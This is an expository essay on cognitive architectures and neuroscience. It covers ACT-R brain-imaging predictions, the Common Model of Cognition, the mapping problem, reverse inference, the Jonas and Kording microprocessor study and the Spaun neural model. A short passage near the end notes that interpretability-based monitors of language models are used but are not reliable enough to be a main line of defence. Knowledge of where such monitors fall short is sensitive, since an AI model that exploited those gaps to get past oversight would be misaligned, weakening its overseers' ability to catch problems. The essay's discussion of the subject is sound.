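The researchers then run an ACT-R model of the task and record when each module is busy. To predict a blood-oxygen curve from this record, they assume that each moment of activity produces a response that rises and falls slowly, and they add these responses together. A common formula for the response is (t/s)^a e^(−t/s), where t is the time since the activity. When a is 4 and s is 1.25 seconds, the response reaches 4% of its peak after one second, 28% after two and 100% after five, then falls to 29% by ten seconds.

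The longer a module is busy, the larger the predicted response. In the earlier example, retrieving the fact took 0.89 seconds without helpful cues and 0.22 seconds with them, so the response in the prefrontal region should be about four times as large without the cues. The response in the region that controls the hand should be the same size in both cases, because the person still presses one key, but it should start later when retrieval is slow. The researchers adjust the height and shape of the curve for each region, so the main test is whether the model predicts how a region's response differs between conditions.

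Yulin Qin, Anderson and five colleagues published an example in 2004, a study of students aged 11 to 14 who were learning to solve equations. The equations took no steps to solve (1x + 0 = 4), one step (3x + 0 = 12) or two (7x + 1 = 29). The students practised for several days, and the researchers scanned their brains on the first and fifth days.

To solve 7x + 1 = 29, the ACT-R model retrieves the fact that 29 − 1 is 28, updates its image of the equation to 7x = 28, retrieves the fact that 28 ÷ 7 is 4, and presses a key. Equations with more steps should therefore produce more activity in the prefrontal and parietal regions, but should only delay the response in the motor region, not increase it. Practice should reduce the prefrontal response because retrieval becomes faster.

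The children used the same regions as adults doing similar problems, and their prefrontal response shrank with practice. Their parietal response also shrank, unlike that of adults, and the researchers took this as a sign that adolescents' brains change more with practice. The researchers' model reproduced both the solution times and the scans.

This kind of test is harder to pass than fitting response times alone. Two models could predict the same total time but different responses in the two regions, if memory retrieval takes most of the time in one model and updating the equation takes most of it in the other. But the comparison depends on having the right regions, and the assignments have changed. In 2003, Anderson and Lebiere linked goals to the prefrontal cortex and declarative memory to the back of the cortex and the hippocampus, a temporal lobe structure important for forming memories.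 By 2008, goals were assigned to the anterior cingulate and retrieval to the prefrontal cortex. The hippocampus might store facts that the prefrontal cortex helps to retrieve, but then one ACT-R module would cover at least two brain regions.

### Searching the whole brain

A match in a region chosen in advance doesn't show that the region matches better than others. In 2013, Jelmer Borst and Anderson instead searched the whole brain for places where activity followed an ACT-R model's predictions for a particular module. They used five existing sets of brain scans, each with an ACT-R model of the task.

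Memory retrieval matched activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, close to the expected prefrontal region, but also in the anterior cingulate, which Anderson and colleagues had assigned to goals. Updates to the imaginal module matched activity in the expected part of the parietal cortex, but also around the same frontal and cingulate regions. These results partly supported the old assignments, but the search did not find a separate region for each module.

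Borst, Anderson and three others then built a map of five modules from scans in the same way. In 2015, they reported applying it to two new experiments, where it did at least as well as the map researchers had drawn from the literature. It also showed where the models of those experiments needed work. The new experiments mattered because a map will naturally fit the scans it came from.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Lebiere, cites both studies as part of decades of detailed matching between brain structures and the mechanisms of architectures. The studies show that ACT-R can make predictions about the brain that turn out to be wrong. It is less clear whether the modules are the right units, because researchers searched only for the activity that ACT-R predicts. If the brain divided the work differently, for example by using one process both to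 retrieve facts and to update the equation, activity in some regions would still match each prediction fairly well.

### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom outlined what they thought the leading architectures had come to share. Between them, they had worked on Soar, ACT-R and the newer Sigma. They first called the outline a standard model of the mind, and later renamed it the Common Model of Cognition. In Route Fifty's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding* (2022), they describe "a striking convergence among architectures" and compare their effort to the Standard Model of particle physics.

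The Common Model specifies which components a humanlike mind has and which of them communicate directly. It isn't a program and can't perform a task. Its five components are perception, action, working memory, a long-term memory for facts, and a procedural memory for skills. Working memory is in the centre, and most information passes through it.

Andrea Stocco and colleagues realised that this was enough to test against brain scans. If each component corresponds to a region, the model predicts which regions influence each other. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* lists the usual assignments:

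- **Perception:** the visual, auditory and other sensory areas.
- **Action:** the motor cortex.
- **Working memory:** the prefrontal cortex.
- **Long-term memory:** the hippocampus and the area around it.
- **Procedural memory:** the basal ganglia.

Stocco and colleagues published their main test in 2021. They used scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain images of healthy young adults. The participants had done tasks involving working memory, emotion recognition, decision-making, analogies, language, arithmetic and social understanding.

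The method, dynamic causal modelling, treats the brain as a few regions that push each other's activity up or down. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, give the equation as

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

where y is the list of activity levels in the five regions and x is the list of outside events, such as a picture appearing. The table of numbers A gives the strength of each connection between regions, and C gives the effect of each event on each region. Suppose the working memory region has an activity of 1, the long-term memory region has an activity of 0, and the connection from working memory to long-term memory has a strength of 0.3. Activity in the long-term memory region then starts rising by 0.3 units a second. An architecture without that connection sets the number to zero, so the same rise has to come from somewhere else.

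For each person and each architecture, a program adjusts the strengths until the predicted blood-oxygen curves match the measured ones as closely as possible. The researchers then compare how well the architectures fit, with a penalty for complexity.

The Common Model had six rivals with the same five regions but different connections. In three of them, every region communicated only with a central hub, which was the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe. The other three were hierarchies in which activity flowed in stages from perception to action, with the basal ganglia in different positions. The Common Model fitted the data better than all six. Sibert and colleagues credit Anderson with the idea of a basal ganglia hub, although they say that none of the rivals was an exact version of ACT-R.

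### The brain at rest

Sibert and colleagues then tested whether the same network would fit brain activity when people are not doing a task. They used scans from 168 Connectome Project participants who had lain still with their eyes open for 14 minutes on each of two days. Because there were no task events to drive activity, they used eight slow waves instead, which rose and fell once every 12.5 to 100 seconds, and let every wave affect every region. This worked against their hypothesis, because the waves could have explained all the activity without any connections between regions.

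The Common Model again did best. The odds in its favour against each rival exceeded 10²⁵⁰ to 1, but the result is less decisive than this suggests. The calculation multiplies the odds for all 168 people, so an average advantage of about 31 to 1 per person would be enough to produce this number. It also assumes that everyone has the same architecture. An analysis that allowed the architecture to vary between people gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the one most likely to fit any given person best.

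The strengths of the connections at rest also had an average correlation of 0.83 with those in each task, almost the same as the average correlation between one task and another, 0.84. This is better evidence than the huge odds, because the method doesn't force the strengths to match.

*Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data* (Hake, Sibert and Stocco, 2021; full version published 2022) inferred a network from the task scans instead of comparing networks drawn in advance. Its method, Granger causality, draws a connection from one region to another if the first region's past activity helps predict the second's activity better than the second's own past does alone. The resulting network shared many connections with the Common Model. However, blood oxygen responds at different speeds in different parts of the brain, so one region can seem to lead another just because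 its blood supply reacts sooner.

In 2022, other researchers used the Common Model to study Parkinson's disease, which damages the supply of dopamine to the basal ganglia. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* applied the model's five-region network to people with the disease and found that the basal ganglia had a stronger influence on other connections. The network can be useful for describing a disease even if its components are not the true parts of the mind.

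### How strong the evidence is

Beating only six rivals is weak evidence that the Common Model is the best network. Five regions allow 20 one-way connections between different regions, and each can be present or absent, which gives more than a million networks, of which the tests compared seven. Dynamic causal modelling can't find the best network by itself, so a better one could easily exist among those nobody tried. The Common Model also has a lot in common with one rival, the prefrontal hub. Sibert and colleagues describe the Common Model, broadly, as a hub network centred on working memory with an extra direct connection between perception and action. Its win over the prefrontal hub may therefore show little more than that this connection helps.

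The regions are also coarse. For the resting scans, Sibert and colleagues chose them by searching a database of published brain scans for five terms, with "visual" standing for all perception and "learning" for procedural memory. The resulting areas overlapped, so the researchers raised the cut-offs until each spot belonged to only one component. The analysis required this, but it removed evidence that one region may serve several functions. The prefrontal cortex, for example, contributes to planning, language and self-control, none of which has its own component in the Common Model.

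The two studies also defined the working memory region differently. The task study used only an area on the left side of the brain, while the resting study included a matching area on the right and other parts of the prefrontal cortex. The similar connection strengths might mean that the network is robust, or that the test isn't very sensitive to which part of the prefrontal cortex represents working memory.

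Still, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom developed the model from work on architectures before anyone ran these tests, and it could have failed them. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, counts the 2021 result as a rare case of testing an architecture without adding any knowledge of a task. This avoids the problem Cooper and Shallice found in Soar, where a modeller could make a failed prediction fit by changing the knowledge given to the model. But it also means the test provides no evidence about rules, chunks or activation, because a theory with a completely different account of how people think could have the same five components and the same connections between them.

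### Architectures in 2025 and 2026

About 50 cognitive architectures were active in 2020, according to a review cited in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025). Newell wanted several unified theories to compete, but with this many, few researchers can know more than a handful well enough to compare them.

Bennett and Gobet also give a recent example of an old problem, in which people do much of the work that a model is supposed to explain. Researchers had used Soar to build a model that could answer "lion" when given "feline with mane". People had written the dictionaries it relied on, which recorded, for example, that dogs have legs and dislike fleas. If nobody had recorded that dogs can sleep under things, the model couldn't use that clue.

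Their own program, CogAct, learns concepts from unprocessed text, chess positions and musical scores, using the same memory mechanisms for all three. They also compared it with individual listeners' judgements about pieces of music, since two people may disagree about whether a new piece sounds like Mozart or Beethoven. This follows Newell's rule against averaging over methods more closely than most models of concepts do, although CogAct covers only one part of cognition.

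Language models now offer a different kind of candidate for a theory of the whole mind. Rosenbloom compares these generative theories with cognitive architectures by separating the fixed architecture from the knowledge that fills it, and the two approaches have nearly opposite strengths. A few general equations can describe a language model's architecture, whereas describing a cognitive architecture often takes a long text or a large program. But the knowledge in a cognitive architecture is easier to read, since an ACT-R model holds it as rules and facts while a trained language model holds it as numbers.

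Cognitive architectures have more kinds of memory than language models and can learn as they go, but they usually contain only enough knowledge for a few tasks. Language models have learned from vast amounts of text and can attempt almost any task. Rosenbloom also thought that generative architectures largely lacked deliberate reasoning, apart from limited forms added through prompting and further training. That part of his comparison is out of date now that models are trained to reason at length. His complaint that generative architectures don't learn continuously from experience still applies to models whose weights stay fixed after training.

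On accuracy, he found that neither approach was good at producing a single system that closely matches people across many domains. ACT-R researchers have mostly built separate models of separate tasks. A few have tried to build "supermodels", single systems that perform many tasks, but it is hard to supply the knowledge for so many tasks by hand. The nearest generative equivalent is Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices in experiments. Orr and colleagues object that, unlike with ACT-R and the Common Model, nobody has tested how Centaur's parts correspond to the organisation of the brain.

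Some researchers have added a language model to a cognitive architecture as a source of knowledge. Rosenbloom considers this one possible path to a system with both the right mechanisms and enough knowledge to use them. For a theory of human thought, it would bring back the problem of the dictionary in a larger form, because researchers might credit the architecture for results that come mostly from the language model.

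## Why cognitive steps and brain parts do not line up, 2004 to 2026

The developers of ACT-R assigned its modules to brain regions and later changed some of the assignments. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which brain parts and processes carry out which steps of a cognitive model. This difficulty, known as the mapping problem, affects any theory of cognition that makes claims about the brain. Poeppel and Embick described the problem for language in *Defining the Relation Between Linguistics and Neuroscience* (2005). Language is a good test case because linguists have analysed its parts in unusual detail.

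### Units that do not match

Part of the problem is that linguists and neuroscientists work at different levels of detail. "The cat is on the hat" and "The hat is on the cat" contain the same words in different structures, and every theory of grammar has to distinguish them. Neuroscientists usually ask much broader questions, such as whether grammar and speech sounds activate different regions. Poeppel and Embick argued that if a brain scan shows no difference between the two sentences, that is no reason to doubt that people represent them differently.

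Better instruments might eventually fix that, but they would not fix what Poeppel and Embick called ontological incommensurability, the lack of any known way to translate the basic units of one science into those of the other. Linguists work with syllables, phrases and operations such as linearization. Grammar nests phrases inside one another, as with "the hat" inside "on the hat", but a speaker can only say one word at a time, so linearization puts the words in order. Neuroscientists work with neurons, columns of cortex and processes such as long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons.

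It is hard to infer either list from the other. The definition of linearization specifies its input and output, but not whether it takes a hundred neurons or a million, or whether any connections have to change. Conversely, a researcher who finds that a connection has grown stronger still doesn't know whether the animal or person has learned a sound, a face or a route.

Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe, is an example of this mismatch. In one study that Poeppel and Embick reviewed, people judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. Some pairs differed in grammar ("The policeman arrested the thief" and "The thief was arrested by the policeman"), and others differed in a single word, such as "lawyer" and "attorney". Part of Broca's area was more active for the pairs that differed in grammar. Many researchers concluded from results like this that Broca's area handles syntax,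 but in other experiments it was also active when people distinguished speech sounds, imagined movements or listened to rhythms.

Poeppel and Embick argued that syntax is not one operation, so it was unlikely to be located in one part of the brain. They suggested looking for smaller operations that several abilities share. One candidate is linearization, or putting elements in order, since speech sounds and movements also have to be produced in order. This might explain the odd mixture of tasks that activate Broca's area. They offered this only as a suggestion and admitted that they had not come close to explaining how neurons would do it.

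Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, separate the "maps" problem from the "mapping" problem. Neuroscientists have been very successful at making maps, for example of how the surface of the retina is laid out across the visual cortex. Progress has been slower on mapping, which means matching the units of a cognitive theory with the units of neurobiology. Poeppel and Adolfi report some progress for small units of speech, such as syllables. They also point out that physics and chemistry were unified only after physicists had changed some of their basic concepts, so psychologists and neuroscientists may both have to revise their lists of basic units.

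Linguists' theories can also be too vague to match with anything in the brain. According to *Linguistics and human brain*, a review of computational work on language, many studies describe a phenomenon without specifying the computation behind it. Its example is the N400, a brain response that varies with a word's context. Researchers have measured this effect many times, but the measurements can't confirm a computation that hasn't been specified.

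### Working backwards from an active region

Brain-imaging researchers often infer a mental process directly from activity in a brain region. Poldrack called this reverse inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) and complained of an "epidemic" of it. In one of his examples, researchers concluded that mother rats found suckling pups more rewarding than cocaine because scans showed that suckling produced more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward.

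The conclusion would follow if the striatum were active only during reward. If other processes also activate it, the activity is only evidence for the conclusion, and that evidence is weaker the more often the striatum is active without reward. Poldrack estimated how often this happens for Broca's area and language, using a database of 3,222 comparisons from published brain scans. A cube of brain tissue 20 millimetres wide in that area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons involving language (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5%).

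Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a new task involves language. Bayes' rule gives the probability after seeing activity in the cube:

P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

So the activity raises the probability from 50% to 69%. If the researcher had started at 20%, a more realistic figure for a process the task was not designed to involve, the activity would have raised it only to 36%. In both cases the odds go up by a factor of about 2.3, and statisticians conventionally treat a factor below 3 as weak evidence.

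A smaller region gives better evidence. The factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide, enough to raise a 50% chance to 82%, but only 1.7 for a cube 40 millimetres wide. Poldrack noted that the region researchers usually call "Broca's area" has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube.

These figures are rough because the database held only part of the literature and used coarse categories. It had an entry for "syntax" but none for anything as specific as linearization. For a unified theory, the coarse categories matter more than the factor of 2.3, because the theorist wants to know which step a person is carrying out, not just whether language is involved.

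Researchers can avoid some of the problem by reasoning in the other direction. Henson (2006) recommended "forward inference", which uses different patterns of activity across the brain to choose between cognitive theories. The ACT-R imaging studies do something similar when a model predicts how a region's response will differ between conditions. But anyone who treats a match between the prediction and the data as proof that people were retrieving facts at that moment is making a reverse inference, and has to ask what else could have activated the region.

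### Many circuits, one rhythm

Even if researchers knew exactly which cells performed a function, the circuits might be tuned differently in different individuals. The best-known demonstration comes from a small group of neurons in the lobster's stomach that produces the pyloric rhythm, a pattern that repeats about every second and a half. A pacemaker fires a burst that silences two other kinds of cell, LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP recovers and fires, followed by PY, and then the pacemaker fires again.

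Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron for each of the three roles. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all realistic but with different electrical properties. Seven connections joined the cells, and each could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to suppress the receiving cell almost completely. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

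About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 real lobsters, and kept only circuits that fell within the normal range on all 15. This left 452,516, or 2.2% of all the circuits. They still included all 150 combinations of cells, and most of the connections could take any strength from the weakest to the strongest. The exception was the connection from LP to PY, which was almost always weak and is also weak in real animals.

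The 2.2% share depends on which values Prinz and colleagues chose to try, so it isn't an estimate of how much real lobsters vary. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits could determine that variation at all. Real circuits also have to keep working when chemical signals change their cells' properties, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that this could rule out some of their solutions. The simulation does show that the rhythm alone doesn't determine the circuit.

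This is a biological counterpart to Townsend's result that serial and parallel models can produce the same response times. A version of Newell's rule against averaging over methods also applies to neuroscience, because if each animal has its own balance of strong and weak connections, the average of many working circuits may not work.

Prinz and colleagues also show five simulated circuits with the same connections at the same strengths but different cells. One produces a normal rhythm, while in another LP fires continuously and the other two cells are silent. A wiring diagram, even with every connection strength marked, would not be enough to tell these circuits apart.

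### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Many neuroscientists hope that much larger and more detailed recordings will solve these problems. This is hard to check on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood. It powered the Apple I, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its main transistors were connected, so the whole chip could be simulated.

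Jonas and Kording already knew the explanation they wanted the methods to find, which a computer science undergraduate can learn in a course. The chip reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right parts of the chip. An arithmetic unit does the sum, and the chip stores the result and reads the next instruction. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

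The chip's "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. To imitate brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest had no effect on whether the games started.

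No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, although the usual logic of such experiments would label some of those 186 that way. Suppose a transistor helps an adder carry a 1, and only Donkey Kong needs that sum before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong, even though carrying a 1 is not a function specific to that game. Testing a fourth game would probably change the list of transistors that appear game-specific.

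Next, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on like a neuron's spike. Some transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness in the last pixel drawn, much as cells in the visual cortex respond to particular features of an image. The researchers knew that the five transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. They suspected that these transistors were more active at some stages of the game, and that brightness happened to differ between stages.

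They also averaged the activity within patches of the chip, as fMRI and some electrical recordings do with brain tissue. The averages showed rhythms that differed between regions and looked a lot like brain signals. Researchers often take such rhythms in the brain as clues to how regions compute or communicate, but on the chip they were by-products.

Granger causality, the method that Hake and colleagues used on the Common Model, did somewhat better. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. But during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A researcher who did not already know the chip's design could not have told which result was correct.

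The most successful analysis used all the transistors together and reduced their activity to six underlying patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The clock and the read-write signal are important features of the chip, but someone who discovered them would still not know that the chip decodes instructions or adds numbers.

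Even the complete wiring diagram helped less than one might expect. A program that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip physically has only one. Some of these types corresponded to real roles, such as holding a value between ticks of the clock. Jonas and Kording still thought wiring diagrams were useful, since they could not have simulated the chip without one. But running the simulation perfectly did not explain how the chip worked.

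### Is the chip a fair test?

Brains differ from microprocessors in ways that might matter. They are noisy, do a huge number of things at once, and can reorganise after damage. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording raised these differences, and compared the chip's scale to a worm's nervous system rather than a mouse's. But they argued that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has no noise, only one kind of part, and no limit on what an experimenter can record or disable.

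That reply works for noise and missing data, but less well for the way the chip is organised. A microprocessor is built to run any program, so the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the games' code, not in the transistors. A brain may have no such clean division between hardware and software. If some brain regions specialise in faces or movements, damage to them could be more informative than damage to a transistor. Jonas and Kording conceded that specialisation in a large mammal's brain far exceeds the chip's, but warned that individual cells within a region often respond in very different ways.

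The experiments were also crude. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one process, whereas Jonas and Kording only studied the chip while it started up three games. They agreed that disabling transistors would have been much more informative if the chip had been doing the same sum repeatedly. They added, correctly, that nobody knows how to make a person do only one mental operation. But a good experiment doesn't require that, because it compares two tasks that differ in one operation.

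So the study is strong evidence against collecting more data and running the standard analyses in the hope that understanding will emerge, but weaker evidence against starting with a hypothesis. As Jonas and Kording say, they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, used a thought experiment to make a similar point about theory. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and finds that the ones with no picture all have damage to the video card. This time the neuropsychologist is right to conclude that the part is specialised for producing the picture, but still doesn't know how it does so.

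### Should behaviour come first?

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer, Poeppel and three colleagues argued that researchers should learn what to look for in the brain from a careful analysis of behaviour. They thought that powerful new tools for recording and controlling neurons had tempted researchers to go straight to the circuits. Switching off a circuit can show that an animal needs it for a task, but not what the circuit contributes, and the same circuit may take part in many tasks. They wanted researchers to work out first what problem the animal is solving and what steps could solve it, and then to test which steps the brain uses through experiments on neurons. Marr had approached vision in a similar order.

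Poeppel and Adolfi give the example of the barn owl, which can find a mouse in the dark by sound alone. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, so an owl could locate the mouse by measuring the difference. In one part of the owl's brain, signals from the two ears travel along fibres of varying lengths, which delay them by different amounts. A neuron there responds most when both signals reach it together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 millionths of a second early, the neuron that responds most is the one whose left-hand fibre delays the signal by 100 millionths of a second more than its right-hand fibre. The neuron that responds most therefore indicates where the sound came from.

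Someone who started with the fibres would have struggled to guess any of this. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would even have measured the delays so carefully without already knowing that owls locate sounds.

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has argued for nearly the opposite approach. He thinks researchers took terms such as "imagination" and "volition" from philosophy and psychology and then looked for them in the brain, with little reason to expect that each would have its own mechanism. He would start from a well-understood brain process, such as long-term potentiation, and look for the behaviour that goes with it. He points out that biologists stopped explaining growth by a "vital force" once they discovered DNA. Poeppel and Adolfi answer that biologists had worked out the main principles of heredity by observing organisms, long before anyone knew what a gene was made of.

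Buzsáki's concern about vocabulary is harder to dismiss than his historical argument. Cognitive neuroscientists begin with a list of abilities, such as memory, attention and language, and *Language and/or memory* points out that the field assumes this list instead of testing it. Studying behaviour carefully does not guarantee a better list. Psychologists derived the "Big Five" personality traits statistically from data on thousands of people, yet according to *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, the traits do not map robustly onto brain structure. The problem could be the traits or the brain measures, such as cortical thickness.

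Another common reply to Poeppel is that the kinds of studies he criticises have produced most of neuroscience's big advances. According to Nautilus' *How Brain Waves Surf Sound Waves to Process Speech*, he accepts this but thinks the field would know more about complex thought and emotion, rather than details of neurons and genes, if it had more often started with the goals behind behaviour.

The owl is a persuasive case for starting with behaviour, but also an easy one. Locating a sound is a well-defined problem with a solution that is easy to write down, and owls seem to have evolved dedicated machinery for it. Abilities such as planning a holiday have neither advantage, so a behavioural analysis of them is more likely to be wrong, and researchers will need evidence from the brain to correct it. Poeppel and Adolfi accept this when they ask for behavioural and brain evidence to count equally.

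### Networks that anyone can inspect

Artificial neural networks provide a newer test of how much full access to a system helps researchers understand it. A researcher can record every unit in a trained network, change any weight and rerun the same input as often as needed. Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that even fairly simple networks remained hard to understand, and suggested that brains might be too, for the same reason, if they learn in a similar way.

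Networks have since become far more capable, and researchers have put much more work into interpreting them. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. His team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, was turning from that goal to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had described a similar change of direction in an earlier talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

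This difficulty, which lack of access can't explain, probably arises because nobody designed the mechanisms. The engineers who built the 6502 put adders in it and named them, but training a language model only adjusts its weights until the outputs improve, and nothing forces the result to divide into parts that people have words for. The same may be true of brains, but they differ from language models in too many ways for the comparison to establish it.

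Anthropic's researchers have had more success with a narrower task, translating some of a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The company already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Such a translation can be useful even if it omits most of the mechanism, but a theorist explaining how the model thinks needs the missing mechanism too.

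## Models built up from simulated neurons, 2005 to 2026

One response to the mapping problem is to build a cognitive model out of simulated neurons from the start, so that the modeller knows which cells carry out each step. The best-known attempt is Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and six colleagues at the University of Waterloo presented in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). Spaun has 2.5 million neurons and, according to *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits* (Stewart and Eliasmith, 2014), 60 billion connections. It takes in a series of small images of digits and symbols and writes its answer with a simulated arm.

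### From vectors to spikes and back

Spaun's neurons are simple. Each one adds up its input, which gradually leaks away, and fires a spike when the total reaches a threshold. A group of neurons represents a vector, which is a list of numbers. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012), in *Spaun*, give the current flowing into a neuron as

J = α(e · x) + b

where x is the vector the group represents, e is the neuron's preferred vector, α is its sensitivity and b is a constant background current. To calculate e · x, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add the results. The neuron therefore fires most when x points in its preferred direction.

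Suppose x is (0.6, 0.2), and four neurons have preferred vectors e of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If each fires 50 + 50(e · x) spikes a second, their rates are 80, 20, 60 and 40. Multiplying each neuron's preferred vector by its rate, adding the results and dividing by 100 recovers x. The first number is (80 − 20)/100, or 0.6, and the second is (60 − 40)/100, or 0.2. Spaun's neurons respond nonlinearly, so its builders used the decoding weights that minimized the squared error over the whole range of vectors.

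The same weights determine the connections between groups. For a second group to represent half of x, a neuron in it with preferred direction (1, 0) needs a connection of 0.005 from the first neuron, −0.005 from the second and none from the others. Its input is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is half of 0.6. A group can also act as a memory if it connects to itself in a way that reproduces its own vector, because it then keeps up the same activity after the input stops.

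### Binding a digit to its position

Spaun has a vector for each digit. Adding the vectors for 4 and 7 would not distinguish the list "4, 7" from "7, 4", so each digit has to be tied to a position. Smolensky's method of multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other would do this, but two vectors of three numbers would produce nine numbers, and binding the result to a third vector would produce 27. Spaun instead uses circular convolution, which Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, proposed as a way round this growth. It adds up the nine products in threes, so the result has three numbers again. Binding c to x gives

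t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

If the digit 4 is (1, 0, 3) and the first position is (2, 2, −1), binding them gives (8, −1, 5). If 7 is (0, 1, −1) and the second position is (2, −1, 2), binding them gives (3, 0, −3). The sum of the two results, (11, −1, 2), represents the list 4, 7.

A related operation, circular correlation, approximately reverses the binding. To find the first digit, take c as the first position and t as the list:

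y₀ = c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂
y₁ = c₂t₀ + c₀t₁ + c₁t₂
y₂ = c₁t₀ + c₂t₁ + c₀t₂

The result is (18, −9, 27). Dividing by 9, the sum of the squares of the position's numbers, gives (2, −1, 3). This is much closer to the vector for 4 than to the vector for 7, though it doesn't match exactly because the 7 adds some noise. Longer lists add more noise and cause more errors, but using longer vectors reduces the problem. Plate estimated that 512 numbers could comfortably hold three pairs drawn from about a thousand possible items.

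### Selecting the next action

Spaun's control structure is a model of the basal ganglia, which Stewart and colleagues describe as a "neural production system". One of its rules sends the contents of working memory to the motor area if the current image is a question mark and the task is number 1. In the striatum, the input side of the basal ganglia, neurons calculate how well the vectors in the cortex match each rule's conditions. The output side then inhibits every rule except the best match. If three rules match at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, only the first takes effect, and it opens a route between two areas of cortex.

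To recognise a handwritten digit, Spaun receives five images: the letter A, the number 1, an opening bracket, the digit and a question mark. Each appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. The A prepares Spaun for a new task, and the 1 identifies which one. The bracket opens the route from vision to working memory. The visual area compresses the digit from 784 pixels to 50 numbers, and the question mark prompts Spaun to send the stored result to its arm. If the second image is a 3, the same network stores a list and writes it out. ACT-R has a similar structure, since its rules read a few buffers, fire one at a time and are thought to reside in the basal ganglia.

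### Eight tasks

Eliasmith and colleagues tested Spaun on eight tasks without changing the model between them.

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Redraw a handwritten 2 in the same style | Reproduces loops and slants, though imperfectly |
| Recognition | Identify a handwritten digit | 94% correct, against about 98% for people |
| Gambling | Learn which of three options pays best | Adapts when the payouts change |
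| List memory | Repeat 4, 3, 2, 6 | Remembers the first and last items best, as people do |
| Counting | Start at 4 and count on 3 | 419 milliseconds per step, against 344 ± 135 for people |
| Questions | Say which digit was fifth in a list | Answers by position or by digit |
| Finding a pattern | After 0094 → 94 and 0014 → 14, complete 0074 | Gives 74 after about two seconds |
| Reasoning | Complete 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | An adjusted score of 88%, against 89% for people on similar puzzles |

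To find a pattern, Spaun calculates a vector for each example that would turn the example's input into its output. It then averages these vectors and applies the average to the new input, without changing its connections. This is an answer to critics who thought neural networks could not infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to something new.

In one of the more detailed comparisons with people, on list memory, 17 of 22 average scores from a human experiment fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. Stewart and colleagues also report that neurons in Spaun's visual areas and basal ganglia respond like those recorded in real brains. The timing of Spaun's behaviour depends on four parameters, which describe how long the effects of different neurotransmitters last. The builders took these from measurements instead of adjusting them to fit the tasks. The counting speed is therefore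 a prediction, although the human range is so wide that a model counting twice as fast would also have fallen within it.

Spaun can't learn a completely new task, move its eye or handle concepts much beyond the digits 0 to 9. Many brain areas are missing, and those it includes have too few neurons. Its spikes don't always vary as much as those in real brains, and the model explains little about how a brain develops. According to Science News' *Simulated brain mimics human quirks*, one second of Spaun's activity took two hours to compute.

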